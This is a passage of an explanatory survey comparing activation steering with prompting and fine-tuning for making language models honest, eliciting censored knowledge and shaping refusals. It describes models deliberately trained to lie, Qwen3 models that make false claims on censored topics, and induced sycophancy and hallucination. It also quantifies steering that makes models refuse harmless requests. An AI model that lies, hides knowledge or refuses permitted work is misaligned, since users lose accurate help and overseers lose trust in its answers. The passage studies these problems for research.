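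LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses less memory and compute than full fine-tuning. It trains small matrices and adds them to the model's weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method. It uses gradient descent to train one vector both to detect the concept and to make responses containing it more likely, then adds that vector to the model's activations, as in ordinary steering.

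Prompting had the highest average score, 0.894. Difference in means, the method used to produce most honesty and refusal vectors, averaged only 0.239, even though it detected the concepts in text better than any other method (average AUC 0.942). Linear probes detected them almost as well, but steering with their weights hardly worked.

Prompting also improved by about half on the larger model, while steering did not. Larger models follow instructions better, which helps prompting, but their size does not make an added vector more precise.

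These results are weaker evidence about honesty than about concepts in general. A model can easily follow an instruction to mention a bridge, but an instruction to be honest may have little effect when a prompt or earlier training pushes the model to lie, which is when people most want honesty steering.

### Two versions of Gemini

Alex Turner and Kurzeja tested truthfulness directly, on Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5, and reported the results in early 2025. They trained vectors with BiDPO, a method that makes the right answer more likely when the vector is added and less likely when it is subtracted. The training data were 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Prompting and LoRA used the same number of examples. The scores for Gemini 1.5 Flash, some of them calculated from the reported gains, were roughly as follows:

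| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Trained steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

The steering vector worked about as well on the second version of the model as on the first. It no longer beat prompting because the second version learned much more from examples in its prompt. Turner and Kurzeja concluded in hindsight that the first version had been unusually bad at learning from such examples, and that noticing this earlier would have saved them a lot of time.

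LoRA's strong showing is less surprising once one writes out what it does. In its smallest form, which they used, it changes a weight matrix W by adding the product of two vectors, b and a:

(W + baᵀ)h = Wh + (a·h)b

The term that LoRA adds is a steering vector b whose strength, a·h, depends on the activation. Training sets both the direction and the rule for when to apply it, in every layer. Ordinary steering uses a strength fixed in advance. Because LoRA's strength varies, it can reproduce many of the effects of ordinary steering while having little effect on some inputs. It also needed little data, since 16 examples raised the second version's score by 13 points.

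Other early successes disappeared. On the first version, the steered model won 56.6% of comparisons between written answers. On the second, steering made the answers slightly worse, and blind manual ratings confirmed this. An apparent gain on HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, came from reversed labels.

In a post with Kurzeja, Turner called the outcome "largely negative", though he still expected steering to have targeted uses. Even the best results are hard to interpret, because all three methods had enough examples to learn the simple rules that pick out many of TruthfulQA's correct options. The comparison may reflect how well each method picks up a pattern from 256 examples more than how well it makes a model truthful.

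### Models that lie or censor

In November 2025 Anthropic published a comparison of honesty techniques on a varied set of dishonest models, covering five settings in which models state things they believe to be false. According to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of that study, simple approaches worked best, and fine-tuning on general honesty data raised honesty from 27% to 65%. Fine-tuning may have an advantage when an experimenter has recently trained the dishonesty into a model on purpose, because such behaviour could be easier to train out than dishonesty that developed in other ways.

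*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using models that their developers had already trained to censor. Qwen3 models often make false claims about subjects such as Falun Gong or the Tiananmen protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 such topics. The researchers kept the 100 that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately, used 90 of them as the test set and sampled ten answers to each. A judge checked the answers against facts from an uncensored model and scored them from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness.

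The table gives the average honesty score and, after the slash, the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

| Honesty score / answers with a false claim | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 42.8 / 36.6% | 17.2 / 45.4% |
| System prompt asking for honesty or accuracy | 52.3 / 35.2% | 19.8 / 36.2% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 66.1 / 20.7% | 25.8 / 48.4% |
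| No chat template | 62.9 / 16.9% | 34.8 / 29.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 / 32.9% | 40.2 / 37.0% |
| Steering | 59.5 / 24.8% | 25.9 / 46.4% |

"No chat template" means the model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. The text describes a censored AI that dodges the question, then introduces an unbiased AI, and the model has to write the unbiased AI's answer.

Casademunt and colleagues name prompting with examples, sampling without the chat template and honesty fine-tuning as the most reliable methods. They don't include steering, but on the 32B model it beat fine-tuning by 7.5 points and the system prompt by 7. On the 8B model, steering lost to fine-tuning by 14 points and didn't reduce false claims. It did cut the 8B model's refusals from 17.6% to 9.7%, while the system prompt raised them to 35.4%.

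Steering performed this well after a very small search. The researchers used ten questions to choose between two strengths and two depths, halfway and three quarters of the way through the model. They also compared a vector from a single contrast pair with a difference in means from 306 pairs. Both raised honesty by similar amounts, and the researchers kept the difference in means because it reduced false claims. Adding random noise at the same depths helped very little, so the gain from steering probably didn't come just from disturbing the model.

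Some of the best-performing methods may work by disrupting the model's censorship rather than by making it honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations also raised honesty scores, as did fine-tuning on ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The ranking might therefore change for a model whose dishonesty is harder to disrupt.

They also tried the two best prompt-based methods on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B. Both methods greatly raised honesty scores that had started below 30. These models were too large for them to steer or fine-tune, so methods that need only text have a practical advantage.

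### Would better vectors close the gap?

Defenders of steering can reply that these comparisons used weak contrast data and badly chosen layers. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector used more contrast data and a different layer than AuditBench's own vector, and it did far better on that benchmark.

AxBench partly supports this reply. Its positive and negative examples came from different models and answered different requests, so the difference in means probably partly reflects writing style and subject. Difference in means also scored nearly twice as high near the middle of each model as in later layers.

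Even at its better layer, difference in means scored 0.32 on the 9B model, against 1.07 for prompting. ReFT-r1 did much better with the same examples and about equalled LoRA at the earlier layers, so a better way of finding the vector can make steering work about as well as that form of fine-tuning. Training a vector is not enough by itself. Wu and colleagues trained another vector by gradient descent, without the detection objective, and it averaged 0.026, the worst score in the comparison.

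Sparse autoencoder features also did better when they were selected more carefully. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used a supervised procedure to select and label features, and came close to LoRA's reference score on the same benchmark. This partly addresses the low scores that Wu and colleagues reported for these features, some of which they had blamed on poor labels. But LoRA's average was only 0.615, so even matching it would leave prompting well ahead.

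Herbster and colleagues compared their honesty vector with AuditBench's older one on the same family of models, but not with honesty fine-tuning. Nobody seems to have run the decisive test, which would compare their vector with example prompts and fine-tuning on the censored Qwen models, giving each method the same amount of tuning.

New work still compares only some of the methods. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) compares its weight edit with steering on 1,012 general-knowledge questions where the prompt tells the model to lie. It gives steering a fair search, with three layers and five strengths per model. It excludes fine-tuning on the grounds that needing labelled replies and gradients puts its resource requirements in a different class. That is reasonable for readers who have no labelled replies, but the comparison doesn't help those who have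 them decide whether to fine-tune instead.

*Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* argues for steering on grounds other than benchmark results. Filters on prompts and replies can catch malicious inputs, but not a change in the model that arises without a malicious input. Training-time defences require developers to anticipate the threat. Steering can correct the model as it runs, whatever caused the problem. This is a good argument for having a steering vector ready, but the same group's vector only halved the bad advice from one model, and others might simply retrain that model.

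### Moving a vector's effect into the weights

Storing a constant steering vector in a model's biases, as Li and colleagues did, produces exactly the same behaviour as steering. Training can instead make the model produce the desired activations itself.

Ackerman (2024), in *Representation Tuning*, did this for honesty on Llama-2-13b-chat. Ackerman computed honesty vectors from true and false statements, then trained weights in the attention layers to bring the activations closer to them. In outline, training minimises

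loss = (1 − cos(h, v)) + λ × (error in predicting the right answer)

where λ is small. The first term rewards activations that point along v, and the second keeps the output from degenerating into gibberish. Without the second term, a model could satisfy the objective perfectly and write nonsense.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 compared the tuned and steered models' answers to 41 open-ended prompts, such as one where a travel agent answers a customer who asks about complaints. Claude rated the tuned model more honest in 51% of cases and less honest in 27%, and GPT-4's ratings were nearly the same. With so few prompts, neither judge's ratings showed a statistically significant difference. On a set of TruthfulQA questions about common misconceptions, tuning clearly improved the model's answers, while steering had little effect.

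Ordinary fine-tuning did worse on the open-ended prompts and never differed significantly from the original model, but Ackerman had trained it only to choose the letter A or B on simple factual questions. Training on full honest replies would have been a stronger comparison, and it worked in the later studies of dishonest and censored models. The tuned model predicted ordinary text about as well as before, but it seemed more sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

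Another approach, preventative steering, adds the vector during training and removes it afterwards. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme developed it in 2025 using persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as sycophancy or a tendency to hallucinate. They push the model *towards* the unwanted trait while fine-tuning it. Suppose the training data would normally move activations 3 units along the hallucination direction. If steering already supplies those 3 units, the weights don't need to change to produce them. When the vector is removed, the model's activations along that direction are close to where they were before fine-tuning.

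*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* describes a test of this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. They then compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level:

| | Accuracy on the new facts | Effect on MMLU |
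|---|---|---|
| Steering against hallucination after training | 37% | Substantial loss |
| Preventative steering during training | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Steering after training apparently suppressed the new facts along with the invented ones. The model may represent the two similarly, since its original training supported neither. Preventative steering lowered accuracy by 14 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while steering after training lowered it by 56.

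The follow-up also tested training data that didn't encourage any bad trait, including the model's own replies. Preventative steering lowered the scores for sycophancy and hallucination from their normal levels to about zero, with almost no change in MMLU. The simple picture predicts this. If the data require no movement and the experimenter adds 3 units, the weights must learn to subtract 3 to reproduce the data, and that subtraction remains when the vector is removed. The result is ordinary steering away from the trait, stored in the weights. This may do harm that MMLU doesn't measure, because a model with almost no sycophancy might also disagree with users who are right. It therefore needs the same tests of related behaviour as any other steered model.

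### What developers do with steering

Frontier developers mainly use steering for research and pre-release tests. In the system card for its Mythos model, for example, Anthropic reports that amplifying vectors for negative emotions made the model take fewer destructive actions with its tools. An experiment like this helps to show what drives a behaviour, and the developer doesn't have to release the steered model. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to steer the models it offers to the public.

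In Turner and Kurzeja's work on Gemini, steering came close to being used in a product. A team inside Google strongly preferred steering to a system prompt on the first version of the model, but strongly preferred the system prompt on the second version, even with a newly trained vector. The vectors had also lowered MMLU scores when the model reasoned step by step, so the researchers concluded that a product would need conditional steering. A developer who releases models every few months would have to rebuild and retest the vector for each one, while a system prompt usually carries over with small changes.

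### A decision guide

For most people, the choice depends first on their access to the model, because many can only send it text. The table gives a starting point for common cases.

| Situation | Try first | Reason to try steering |
|---|---|---|
| Access to text only | A system prompt, then worked examples | None, since it needs the activations |
| Control of the weights, but strangers write the prompts | Fine-tuning on full replies under hostile prompts | A problem appears after release and retraining would take too long |
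| A few dozen examples | Put them in the prompt, and try a small LoRA | The examples make every request too long |
| Hundreds of good replies | Fine-tuning | A quick check of whether the behaviour can change at all |
| New training that might teach a bad trait | Cleaner training data | Preventative steering, if the data can't be cleaned |
| An audit of a model for hidden behaviour | Varied prompts, including plain text without the chat format | Often worth adding, since users never see a bad answer |

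A shortage of data is a weaker reason to choose steering than people often assume. LoRA fine-tuning worked well with 16 examples on Gemini, and a set of matched pairs large enough to produce a reliable steering vector usually contains enough text for a prompt.

Steering can be cheaper to run than a long prompt. Sixteen examples of 200 tokens each add 3,200 tokens to every request, or 3.2 billion tokens over a million requests. Storing the processed examples for reuse reduces this cost but doesn't remove it. Steering avoids almost all of it, as does a LoRA merged into the weights. Most of the budget for steering goes on testing layers and strengths and checking for side effects. Skipping these tests would save money but remove the main reason to trust the result.

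For refusals, the decision also depends on what a wrong refusal costs. Let p be the share of requests that are harmful, Δc the fall in compliance with them, and Δr the rise in refusals of harmless requests. If H is the cost of one harmful answer and R the cost of one wrong refusal, steering is worthwhile only when

p · Δc · H > (1 − p) · Δr · R

The milder setting that O'Brien and colleagues tried on Phi-3 Mini raised refusals of harmful prompts by 32.4 percentage points and of harmless prompts by 34.6. If 1% of requests are harmful, this setting prevents about 32 harmful answers and causes about 3,400 wrong refusals per 10,000 requests. To justify that, a harmful answer would have to be about 106 times as bad as a wrong refusal, before counting the ten points lost on MMLU.

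A gate greatly lowers the ratio of added wrong refusals to added correct ones. CAST raised refusals on Qwen 1.5 1.8B by 44.9 percentage points for harmful prompts and 2.2 for harmless ones, or about 5 wrong refusals per 100 correct ones if both kinds of prompt are equally common. Its harmless prompts were easy, so the ratio on real traffic would be higher. A service that might help someone make a weapon could accept the ratio with or without a gate, but a medical helpline might accept neither, because a wrong refusal there can delay treatment. The operator should compare steering with a safety prompt and a fine-tuned model by measuring this ratio for all three on the same requests.
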